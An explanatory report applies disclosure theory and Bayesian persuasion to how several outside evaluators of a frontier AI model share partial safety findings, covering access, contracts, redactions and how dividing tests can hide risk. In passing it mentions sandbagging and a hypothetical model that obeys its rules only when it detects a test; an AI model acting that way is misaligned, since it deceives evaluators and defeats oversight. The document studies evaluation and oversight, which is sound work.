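# Several Evaluators, One Frontier AI Model: Why Partial Safety Findings Are Hard to Combine into a Complete Public Disclosure

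## What each evaluator knows, and what a complete disclosure would require

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Companies that build such models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own safety tests and also let outside organisations, called evaluators, test the models, often before release. An evaluator normally sees only part of the evidence about a model (its slice) and depends on the developer for money, access, or permission to publish its findings. Readers outside the company then have to judge the model's safety from a few partial accounts.

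When can several evaluators together give the public a complete account? Economists and computer scientists have studied similar questions for decades, in work on sellers who hide defects, auditors paid by their clients, and computers that must act together over unreliable connections. Almost none of that work concerned AI, so applying it to AI evaluators is an analogy, and it fits some cases better than others.

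### Who tests what

In a safety evaluation, testers try to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, and whether its safeguards hold. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these evaluations the best available tool for judging a model's safety, though an imperfect one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is more cautious. It considers an independent evaluation a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and thinks the science is too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

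Developers report their own results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI also includes summaries of outside tests there, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming and deception, planning for laboratory work, and offensive hacking. Several organisations shared this work because the same team can seldom judge both a virology protocol and a software exploit.

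Evaluators also differ in their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Independently of these levels, developers vary in how much they explain about the model and how many days they allow for testing. OpenAI gave the evaluators of hacking and biology versions of its model with and without safety measures, while several other organisations could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI notes that some cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms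 in a test, may show up only in that reasoning. An evaluator who cannot read it could therefore miss those cases, even with a flawless test.

Good security practice further narrows what each evaluator knows. Charnock and colleagues borrow several safeguards from other industries, including the separation of duties and "least privilege" access, which limits each evaluator to the information its role requires. A developer can therefore end up with many evaluators who each have only part of the information, without wanting to hide anything.

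The same researchers describe the risk of limited access mainly as false negatives, meaning that evaluators miss dangerous abilities the model has. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators have since gained much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In November 2026, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that staff of four organisations would become "embedded assessors" at OpenAI. In this arrangement, called embedded evaluation, outside staff work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems. They can learn more this way, but the arrangement does not settle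 what they may disclose. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

A regulator, a government institute, or a safety committee of the developer's own board may see more of the evaluators' findings than the public does. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends giving the public enough information to understand the results at little risk of misuse. Governments and independent oversight bodies can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need every detail, including the vulnerabilities, because they have to repair them.

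### Complete disclosure is less than publishing everything

In this report, complete disclosure means publishing all the findings a reader needs to check the overall safety conclusion, without the details that would enable harm. Suppose an evaluator discovers a phrasing that makes a model explain how to attack a power grid. The reader needs to know that such a phrasing exists, how often it works, and how much effort it took to find, but not the phrasing itself.

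The Canadian guidance makes much the same distinction between what to publish and what to withhold. By default, evaluators should be as transparent as possible, stating what they wanted to measure, how they measured it, which version of the model they tested, how uncertain the result is, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold datasets about weapons or cyberattacks and methods for defeating safeguards, because attackers could use them as a guide. They should also keep a good part of their test questions private, because published questions end up in the training data of later models and make the test worthless. They can instead describe how they built and checked the withheld material.

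Developers have further reasons for caution. Anthropic says that it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Word probabilities from a model can let an outsider work out parts of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They add that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They also think that technical and legal safeguards can probably contain these risks when evaluators are given more access. The risks of publication are harder to contain, because a published secret cannot be withdrawn.

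Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the public should see evaluators' evidence and not only their verdict. Cotra's reason is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so any verdict depends on judgement. Publishing the evidence would also let rival developers learn from one another's safety practices, which they find hard to do in private. Outside scientists, who do not profit from speed as company staff do, could reach their own view, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that redactions and limited staff rule out perfect transparency, and that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright.

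Much of this disagreement is smaller than it seems. Where the worry is misuse, an evaluator can usually report the finding and leave out the details that would enable misuse. Trade secrets are more difficult, because a conclusion may rest on facts about how a company trains its models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help rival developers move faster. The redactions could protect a commercial lead, but they could also be a safety measure, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower frontier AI development. Either way, the public cannot check the conclusions, and some conclusions may allow no complete public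 disclosure at all. For those, the nearest substitute is a trusted body that sees the evidence.

### Distributed, mutual and common knowledge

"The evaluators know that the model is dangerous" can mean several different things. Halpern and Moses (1990) distinguished these meanings in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* to reason about networks of computers, and their definitions apply to any group.

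Suppose three evaluators test one model. The first tests hacking skill and finds that the model can break into company networks, but refuses in every test where an ordinary user asks it to. The second finds that the model also has dangerous knowledge of biology and reliably refuses to share it. The third studies deceptive behaviour using only harmless tasks, and finds that the model follows its rules when it detects a test but often breaks them otherwise. Together, these findings imply that the model has dangerous skills and that its refusals in tests are weak evidence that it would refuse in real use. We call this fact φ. No single evaluator knows φ, because the first two trust the refusals they observed and the third doesn't know that the model has dangerous skills.

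The group nevertheless has *distributed knowledge* of φ, which Halpern and Moses define as what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows. If the third evaluator calls the first and they share what they know, someone in the group knows φ. If an employee of the developer explains φ to each of the three in a separate private message, everyone knows φ, which Halpern and Moses write as Eφ and others call *mutual knowledge*. But the first evaluator cannot tell whether the other two received a message, so it does not know that they know. If the employee instead explains φ on a call with all three, φ becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that each evaluator knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

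In symbols, E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, E³φ adds another layer, and common knowledge, Cφ, requires Eᵏφ for every number k. With Sφ for "someone knows φ" and Dφ for distributed knowledge, each state implies the next:

Cφ → … → E²φ → Eφ → Sφ → Dφ → φ

A puzzle that Halpern and Moses retell shows why the upper layers matter. Two children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that its own forehead is muddy. Both muddy children already knew what he announced, since each could see the other, but the announcement changes what they can work out. Both answer no to the first question. Each then reasons that if its own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes, so both answer yes to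 the second question. Without the announcement, they would keep answering no forever. Telling each child privately would not have helped either, because neither would have learned what the other knew.

Halpern and Moses distinguish *fact discovery*, which turns distributed knowledge into something that at least one member of the group knows, from *fact publication*, which turns a fact into common knowledge. A complete public account of a model needs both, since somebody has to combine the evaluators' partial findings and the result has to be made public.

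Halpern and Moses prove that a group cannot reach common knowledge, strictly defined, through messages that might fail to arrive. They also study weaker states that a group can reach and that often suffice. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) revises the definition for settings where common knowledge in the traditional sense never arises. The analogy has another gap that probably matters more for evaluators. In this theory one can know only what is true, but evaluators have estimates. The Canadian guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, whose score on similar questions could plausibly lie anywhere from 74% to 89%. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it. Evaluators who pooled such partial evidence might have a better-informed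 discussion without agreeing on a conclusion.

### Fees, access and permission to publish

Developers pay only some of their evaluators. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or as credit for using its models, but some decline it. It says that no payment depends on the results. That rule protects an assessor's fee for the current job but cannot guarantee another contract. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better.

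METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free model access from those companies for its evaluations and other research. Before a model is released, only its developer can provide that access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told the news site Axios that companies grant access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side." In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers also complained that they get days where they used to get weeks, and that they share one capped connection to a model with other testers. Chan attributed both problems to evaluators' dependence on developers for access.

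The sample contract terms that OpenAI released in November 2025 require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it, and OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The terms treat as confidential any output of a model that the public cannot yet use, along with anything the assessor discovered by using it. They also cover unreleased versions of a model, which would seem to include the versions without safety measures that reveal most about its abilities. They forbid disclosure "to others", with no exception in the published excerpts for fellow evaluators. Under such terms, the three evaluators in the example could not lawfully share these findings with each other unless OpenAI agreed. The developer, which reviews all their reports, could combine the findings at any time.

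Other terms give the evaluator more freedom. For its work at Anthropic in 2026, METR accepted that the company could redact any non-public information, but kept the right to say that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended significantly on it. With such a redaction statement, readers still can't see the missing evidence, but they know that it exists and roughly how much it matters. The amount missing can be large. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on a private version of a document that the public could read only in redacted form.

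### Three obstacles to a joint account

These dependencies give an evaluator reasons to stay silent. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding may lose future access, while withholding it may do the evaluator very little harm as long as no outsider can tell that the finding exists. Having more evaluators might help, because each has to consider what the others will reveal, or it might make matters worse, because each can leave the unpleasant task of publishing to someone else.

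The developer can also shape the outcome before anyone has found anything, by how it divides the work. In the example, two evaluators each found a dangerous skill but had no reason to doubt the model's refusals, while the third had reason to doubt them but found no dangerous skill. All three could publish in good faith without any single report revealing the danger. A reader could find it only by comparing all three reports, and only if each was detailed enough.

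Even evaluators who have seen the danger and want to warn the public may hesitate to go first, because a developer would find it easier to end one evaluator's access than to end all three's at once. Each may therefore be willing to publish only if the others do too. Telling all three about the danger in a private message would not assure any of them that the other two will publish.

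## Theory of voluntary disclosure: when adding evaluators brings out more evidence, and when less

Economists first studied voluntary disclosure in cases where everyone knows that a party has evidence and wonders why it has not produced it. A party in that position finds it very hard to stay silent. Later theory explains what allows a party to stay silent and how its silence depends on what others are likely to publish.

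### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who knows exactly what they are selling and cannot lie about it, because buyers can check any claim afterwards. In Grossman's example, the seller has a box that might hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can state the number, make a vaguer true statement such as "there are at least six apples", or say nothing. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to state the true number, even when it is low.

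Suppose a party has a test result between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It wants readers to believe the result is high, and it can either publish the true result or stay silent. If only parties with results above 0.8 publish at first, readers expect a silent party's result to be 0.4 on average. A party with 0.6 would then look better if it published, as would any other silent party with a result above 0.4. Once they all publish, readers expect an average of 0.2 from those still silent, so parties with results between 0.2 and 0.4 have a reason to publish too. The next round lowers the average to 0.1, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. If results below some threshold T stayed hidden, readers would expect a silent party's result to be T/2 on average, and a party with a result just under T would gain by publishing, so only T = 0 is stable.

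Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each of them. The buyer ends up knowing everything that matters for the purchase. Milgrom acknowledged that the proof requires the buyer to be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In that case there is an equilibrium (neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour) where the salesman reports only the most favourable items. The buyer correctly assumes that the missing items are no better than the worst one reported, but never learns what they were. A short summary of a long evaluation could leave its readers in the same position.

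Unravelling also requires that some party always gains by setting itself apart. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies settings where this fails. For example, a buyer who proves exactly how much a product is worth to her invites the seller to charge that much, so she may prefer to stay vague. The paper also lists obstacles from earlier work, including naive readers who don't treat silence as bad news, a possibility economists have tested in the laboratory. The two obstacles that matter most for evaluators are a cost of publishing and doubt about whether the evidence exists.

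### A cost of publishing

Suppose that publishing costs the party an amount c, measured on the same scale as the readers' belief. The party now publishes a result x only if x − c is at least as high as what readers would believe after silence. Let T be the result at which it is indifferent. Readers who see silence know that the result is below T and expect T/2, so

T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

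With c = 0.2, the party hides every result below 0.4, which is 40% of all results. Readers take silence to mean a result of 0.2, and a party with a result of exactly 0.4 ends up with 0.2 whether it publishes or not. With c = 0.01, it hides only the worst 2%. When c is 0.5 or more, it publishes nothing. The equation is a special case of one in Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, which trace the idea to papers by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s.

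Not every cost has this effect. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible unless the cost sometimes exceeds the whole benefit of publishing. If the cost in the example were a quarter of the result, a party with a result of 0.1 would lose 0.025 and keep 0.075, which is still more than the zero that fully sceptical readers would assign to silence. A fixed cost stops unravelling because a party with a very bad result gains too little from publishing to cover it. The size of the cost therefore matters less than whether it deters parties from publishing the results that readers most need to see.

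### Doubt about whether the evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back news, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One answer is that shareholders can't be sure the manager has any news, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has none.

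Let p be the probability that the party has evidence, and suppose that a party without evidence can't prove that it has none. Publishing is free. If the party hides results below T, silence can arise in two ways. With probability 1 − p the party has nothing, and readers' best guess of the result is 1/2. With probability pT it has a result below T, which averages T/2. What readers believe after silence is the weighted average of the two:

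[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT].

A party with a result of exactly T must be indifferent, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives

pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

The party hides results below about 0.41 when p = 0.5 and below about 0.24 when p = 0.9. Even at p = 0.99 the threshold is 0.09, so a small doubt lets the party hide a noticeable share of bad results. The share of silent parties that are hiding something changes more than the threshold does, rising from about 29% at p = 0.5 to about 68% at p = 0.9, but readers still can't tell which ones they are.

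Smith suggests that a cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for silence when outsiders know that a company has the information, as when it blacks out parts of a contract that it has to file with the US securities regulator. Dye's explanation fits better when outsiders don't know whether the company has it, as with a drug trial whose results could arrive at any time. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a case in between. A new hedge fund shows investors its recent returns, but they don't know when it started trading and so can't tell how many earlier, worse months it has left out. Similarly, the public often knows that an evaluator tested an AI model, but not how many tests the evaluator ran or what the unpublished ones showed.

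### When rivals bring out the truth

Courts have opposing lawyers argue partly in the hope that one side will expose what the other hides. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when that hope is justified. If the decision maker understands the parties' motives and knows what evidence to ask about, scepticism alone may bring everything out without rivals, as it does in Grossman's example. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, adding rivals is generally not enough, but they can make up for these weaknesses when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

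The mechanism is easiest to see when two rival parties both know the truth and can prove it for free. If readers were about to make the wrong choice, the party that would benefit from the right one could publish the proof and change their minds. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) uses this argument to show that readers never do worse with two such rivals than with one party alone.

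Evaluators that all depend on one developer are not rivals in this sense. They all face the same risk from a finding the developer dislikes, and none gains commercially from exposing what another has left out. A competing developer might well want the finding known, but it has no access to the evidence. Even an evaluator that badly wants to warn the public can prove only what its own evidence shows, so if the hacking evaluator in the earlier example stays silent, the biology evaluator can't publish the hacking results instead.

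Most earlier work with several informed parties avoided this second difficulty by giving them all the same evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives each party its own evidence and adds costs, which brings the theory much closer to the evaluators' situation.

### How one party's disclosure affects another's

In their game, readers want to know which of two answers is true, for example whether a product is safe or unsafe. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the odds. Each party receives evidence with a probability below one, so a silent party may have none, as in Dye's theory. The parties' evidence is independent given the true answer. If the product is safe, one party's favourable result doesn't make another's more likely. All parties then decide at the same time whether to publish. They can't falsify evidence, but a party that has evidence can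 pretend to have none.

Each party cares only about what readers end up believing, not whether it is true. Some parties want readers to assign as high a probability as possible to "safe", others want it as low as possible, and everyone knows each party's preference. A ten-point change matters equally to a party wherever it starts. Publishing costs the party c. If c is positive, it is a *disclosure cost*, such as a lawyer's fee or the loss of a secret that competitors could use. If c is negative, the party instead bears a *concealment cost* for staying silent. For example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of deaths and injuries. Both costs can be present at once, and the larger one determines whether c is positive or negative.

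Kartik and colleagues prove three main results:

- With no cost either way, each party publishes exactly what it would have published alone. Readers gain from every additional party, because they simply receive more evidence.
- With a disclosure cost, disclosures are *strategic substitutes*. The more one party publishes, the less another is willing to publish.
- With a concealment cost, disclosures are *strategic complements*. The more one party publishes, the more another is willing to publish.

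The reason is that a silent party's belief can differ from what readers infer from its silence. In the running example, suppose the party's result is the probability of "safe" given its evidence, and publishing costs 0.2. When it is the only party, it hides results below 0.4, and readers take its silence to mean 0.2. A party with a result of 0.4 therefore thinks that readers are too pessimistic, but it can stay silent because correcting them would gain it only 0.2, the same as the cost of publishing.

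Now a second party joins. The first party trusts its own evidence, so it expects any further honest evidence to move readers, on average, from 0.2 towards 0.4. Kartik and colleagues proved this general result about beliefs in earlier work and call it "information validates the prior". The first party now has more reason to stay silent, because the second party will probably correct part of the readers' mistake anyway.

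The effect can be large. If the second party has the same costs and also publishes results above 0.4, the first party can expect readers to estimate about 0.25 when it stays silent about a result of 0.4. Publishing that result would still leave it with only 0.2. Both parties therefore raise their thresholds to about 0.55, so each hides about 55% of its results instead of the 40% it would hide alone.

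With a concealment cost, the gap is reversed. Suppose that each party has evidence half the time and that hiding it costs 0.1. A party on its own hides results below about 0.32, and readers estimate a silent party's result at about 0.42. A party at the threshold knows that if it stays silent, readers will overestimate its result by about 0.1, which offsets the cost of hiding it. It expects a second party's evidence to move readers' estimate down towards the truth, so it gains less from silence and publishes more. In this example the change is small, with both parties' thresholds falling to about 0.31.

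The substitutes result holds even when the parties want opposite things, so the authors reject free-riding, where each party leaves a shared task to someone else, as the explanation. A party that wants readers to think "unsafe" expects them to misjudge its silence and expects its opponent's evidence to correct them, just as a party that wants them to think "safe" does.

The main results hold for any number of parties, and when readers don't know which way a party leans. The same logic applies when parties publish one after another. With a disclosure cost, the first to decide publishes less if the second is more likely to have evidence. The logic also applies to a single party when readers will get some information from an ordinary outside source. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) had already described the contrast between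 substitutes and complements.

### When an extra party leaves readers worse off

When disclosure is costly, adding a party gives readers another source of evidence, but each source publishes less. Kartik and colleagues show by example that readers can lose more than they gain.

In the example, the starting odds are even, and each party has evidence with probability 0.8. The evidence puts the probability of "safe" at 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, and publishing lowers a party's payoff by 0.36. A single party that wants readers to think "safe" publishes when its evidence puts that probability at 0.7 or 1. At 0.7, its payoff is 0.34 if it publishes and about 0.31 if it stays silent. If there is also an opponent that wants readers to think "unsafe", the first party's payoff from silence at 0.7 rises to at least 0.3414, so it no longer publishes that evidence. The same reasoning applies to the opponent, so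 each party publishes only conclusive evidence, and the readers' average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19.

Lowering the cost of publication can also hurt readers. If the cost in this example were 0.38, there would be an equilibrium in which one party published nothing and the other again published both of its favourable findings, returning the readers' error to 0.1864. Lowering the cost from 0.38 to 0.36 could therefore leave readers worse off, whereas a lower cost never hurts them when there is only one party.

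The harm in this example is about 2%, and it depends on costs chosen to produce it. In the running example with c = 0.2, adding a second party reduces readers' average squared error from about 0.17 to 0.14, even though each party hides more. Extra parties can therefore do harm, but the example of harm gives no reason to expect it as a rule. The firmer result is that, under a disclosure cost, two parties together reveal less than one would predict from how each behaves alone.

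These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the parties' evidence is independent. If two parties hold the same evidence, want the same thing and can publish for free, each publishes more when the other is present. For example, if each has the evidence with probability 0.5, at least one has it with probability 0.75, and the threshold for publishing falls from 0.41 to 0.33. If parties with the same evidence want opposite things, each publishes less than it would alone, even when publishing is free.

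The second assumption is that equal changes in readers' belief are worth the same to the disclosing party. The paper shows that the result reverses for some parties who fear a very bad opinion far more than they value a very good one. Their disclosures are complements under a disclosure cost and substitutes under a concealment cost. An organisation that a single scandal could ruin might be such a party.

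### What this suggests about evaluators

None of these theories was developed for AI evaluators, so they apply here by analogy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need access to the leading AI models and the developers' permission to assess them. An evaluator that might lose this access by publishing a finding faces a disclosure cost. If the developer must approve every publication and refuses, the effect is the same as a disclosure cost too high for any finding to be published.

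If the analogy holds, hiring more evaluators while leaving them equally dependent would make each one more reticent. An evaluator with a moderately worrying result could reason that other reports, or users' experience after release, will correct the public's impression, and that its own report isn't worth a lost relationship. The public might still learn more in total, as readers do in the running example, but five evaluators would disclose less than five times as much as one.

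A duty to report redactions would work in the other direction. If evaluators had to state what their reports left out, and faced fines or lost reputation if they didn't, hiding a finding would carry a concealment cost. Once that penalty outweighed the risk of losing access, each evaluator's openness would encourage the others'. The duty would also remove much of the doubt that Dye described, because readers would know that evidence existed. In the theory, a party that is certain to have evidence and loses nothing on balance by publishing discloses everything.

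An evaluator can respond to that pressure only if it is free to publish. If the developer made the redaction, readers' suspicion should fall on the developer, which can cite trade secrets as an innocent explanation. METR's redaction statements about its work at Anthropic alert readers to missing evidence but can't force its disclosure.

The theory also suggests caution about partial remedies. According to the California report, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a "safe harbor" to protect independent safety research from legal liability. This would lower the cost of disclosure for all evaluators. With several parties, Kartik and colleagues find that lowering disclosure costs has an ambiguous effect as long as some cost remains. Some could remain under a safe harbor, because protection from lawsuits would not by itself protect an evaluator's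 access. The harm in their example is small, so the result is only a weak argument against a safe harbor, but it does suggest pairing one with a penalty for concealment.

The analogy is imperfect because the game imposes the same penalty for publishing any finding, whereas a developer would presumably punish only unwelcome ones. An evaluator that wanted the developer to look good would hide unwelcome findings anyway and could safely publish flattering ones, so the risk to its access would hardly change its behaviour. The risk matters most to an evaluator that wants to warn the public, since it risks its access by publishing the findings it most wants to publish. The substitutes result therefore fits best for the evaluators the public most relies on for bad news.

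A larger difference is that many evaluators may care more about accuracy than about the developer's image. Such an evaluator would publish everything if publishing were free. If publishing were costly, it would hide the results that would change readers' estimates least. Suppose that readers assume a result of 0.5 when nothing is published, that the evaluator wants to reduce their squared error, and that publishing costs 0.04 on that scale. The evaluator then publishes only results that differ from 0.5 by more than 0.2, because 0.2² = 0.04. Results between 0.3 and 0.7 stay hidden, while a result of 0.1 is published. This is much better for the public than a party that hides everything bad, although a high enough cost would silence even this evaluator.

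For evaluators of this kind, the effect of other evaluators depends on how their findings fit together. If two evaluators measure much the same thing, the second report adds little and may not be worth losing a relationship over. If their findings complete one another, as in the example of the three evaluators, each is worth more once the others are published. An evaluator that cares about accuracy would then have more reason to publish if it expected the others to do so, even under a disclosure cost.

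The same example violates the assumption of independence. The AI model there is dangerous only if it has dangerous skills and its refusals are unreliable. If it is not dangerous, at least one of these conditions must be false, so evidence that it has the skills is also evidence that its refusals are reliable. The prediction that evaluators will hold back more as others publish is therefore most credible when each slice bears on the model's safety separately, and least credible when the slices mean little until combined. The developer has a large say in which situation arises because it chooses what each evaluator tests.

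## Theory of information design: how dividing the evidence can hide a risk

In theories of disclosure, someone already has the evidence and decides whether to publish it. But a developer can also influence what the public learns before there are any findings to withhold, by choosing which tests to run and who runs them. Economists call the study of such choices information design. Its central result is that a well-chosen test can sway even readers who know exactly why it was chosen.

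### One developer and one test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model using the example of a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to present to a judge. The same numbers can be applied to an AI developer and a regulator. Suppose the regulator approves a model if it thinks the model is at least 50% likely to be safe, and both sides initially put that probability at 30%. The developer wants approval whether or not the model is safe. It chooses a test, the regulator sees how the test works, and the developer must report the result truthfully.

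Without a test, the regulator always refuses. With a perfect test, it approves 30% of the time. The developer can do better with a test that every safe model passes and some unsafe models pass too. If an unsafe model passes with probability q, the probability that a model is safe once it has passed is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

The regulator needs this to be at least 0.5, so q can be at most 3/7. At q = 3/7, the probability of a pass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the developer wins approval 60% of the time.

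No other test would lead to approval more often. The regulator's estimates after the test, averaged over all possible results, must equal its initial 30%. If the regulator approves with probability a, and its estimate is at least 50% whenever it approves, those cases contribute at least 0.5a to the average. So 0.5a cannot exceed 0.3, and a cannot exceed 0.6.

The regulator knows that half of the models it approves are unsafe, and it is only just willing to approve them. But the test is worthless to the regulator because it does not increase the number of correct decisions. Out of 100 such models, the regulator would judge 70 correctly by refusing them all. With the test, it correctly approves 30 and correctly refuses 40, which is also 70. Such a test need not look suspicious. A short test that catches only crude failures might have this effect, and a tight schedule might allow nothing more.

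A stricter standard would help. If the regulator could commit to approving only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the developer's best test would pass all 30 safe models and about 3 unsafe ones, and the regulator would judge about 97 of the 100 correctly. But the commitment is hard to keep when a model turns out to be 80% likely to be safe, because approving it then looks like the better choice. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose how to test what they sell. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a higher certification standard can improve the information buyers get.

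Real evaluations only partly fit the basic model. The model assumes that the developer knows no more than the regulator when it chooses the test, but real developers have usually run their own tests by then. It also assumes that nobody can hide or distort the result, but some real contracts let the developer approve or redact the report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption of honest reporting. In its example, a central bank sometimes issues an honest report and sometimes a message chosen by a political leader, and the firm that reads it cannot tell which. In the regulator example, the developer could make up for a small chance that it could turn a fail into a pass by choosing a stricter test. If that chance were above 3/7, even a perfect test would not win approval. A developer that wants outsiders to believe good results therefore has some reason to give up control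 over the report.

### Two perfect tests that reveal nothing

A developer can also leave the regulator uninformed without weakening any test. Suppose a serious risk exists only if a model has a dangerous capability and its safeguard fails. The two problems are independent and each has a probability of 0.3, so the risk exists with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. One evaluator tests for the capability and another tests the safeguard, both with perfect accuracy.

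| Problems the model has | Probability | Capability evaluator's estimate of the risk | Safeguard evaluator's estimate of the risk | Estimate if they pool their findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Capability only | 21% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Safeguard failure only | 21% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Neither | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose that each evaluator reports only risks above 50%. Neither will ever report anything. Because they are silent in all four cases, a reader who knows this rule learns nothing from their silence and still puts the risk at 9%. A single evaluator running both tests under the same rule would report the risk exactly when it exists, which is 9% of the time.

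Lowering the threshold to 25% would work here. Each evaluator would report whenever it found its half of the risk, and a reader who saw two reports would know that the risk was real. But dividing the evidence more finely can push each evaluator's estimate below any fixed threshold. If the risk required three independent problems and each had its own evaluator, an evaluator who found one would put the risk at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. With four problems, the figure would be 2.7%.

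The evaluators' low estimates also depend on the two problems being independent. If the safeguard failed in 60% of models with the capability, the capability evaluator would estimate the risk at 60% and report it. An evaluator who suspects that the problems tend to occur together should therefore be quicker to report a risk, but someone who has seen only part of the evidence may find it hard to judge whether they do.

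Disclosure would be more reliable if each evaluator published what it found in its own slice ("the model has this capability"), however small the overall risk appeared. Readers could then combine the findings themselves. A single private message could also be enough. If the capability evaluator told the safeguard evaluator what it had found, the safeguard evaluator would raise its estimate from 30% to 100% and report the risk under the original rule.

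A developer that cared only about approval would prefer the evaluators not to share their findings. A regulator with the 50% standard would start out 91% confident that this model was safe, so it would approve the model unless it learned something alarming. It always approves under the division, but it would refuse in 9% of cases if the evaluators pooled what they found.

Specialised expertise and good security practice can also lead a developer to divide the evidence this way, so the division is not evidence of such a motive. OpenAI divided its outside tests largely by expertise. Different teams may also test the capability and the safeguard simply because the two require different methods. It would be more telling if a developer refused to let anyone outside the company read all the findings together, although confidentiality could be an honest reason even for that.

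### Competition among parties who can test everything

Adding evaluators does not necessarily lead to fuller disclosure, even though a developer would find it harder to control what all of them reveal. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that competition can lead the parties to reveal either more or less than they would if they colluded. It identifies a condition on the available tests which guarantees that competition will not lead them to reveal less, whatever the parties want. Without that condition, the guarantee fails for some preferences.

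The companion paper *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows most clearly what the condition requires. It assumes that every party can run any conceivable test at no cost. Each party can then add any information it likes to what the others reveal, but cannot take any away, so an outcome is stable only if no party would gain by revealing more. Under these conditions, the set of stable outcomes never becomes less informative when parties stop colluding, when more parties join or when their interests diverge further. This also holds if the parties see their results privately, as long as they can prove them and readers know which tests they ran.

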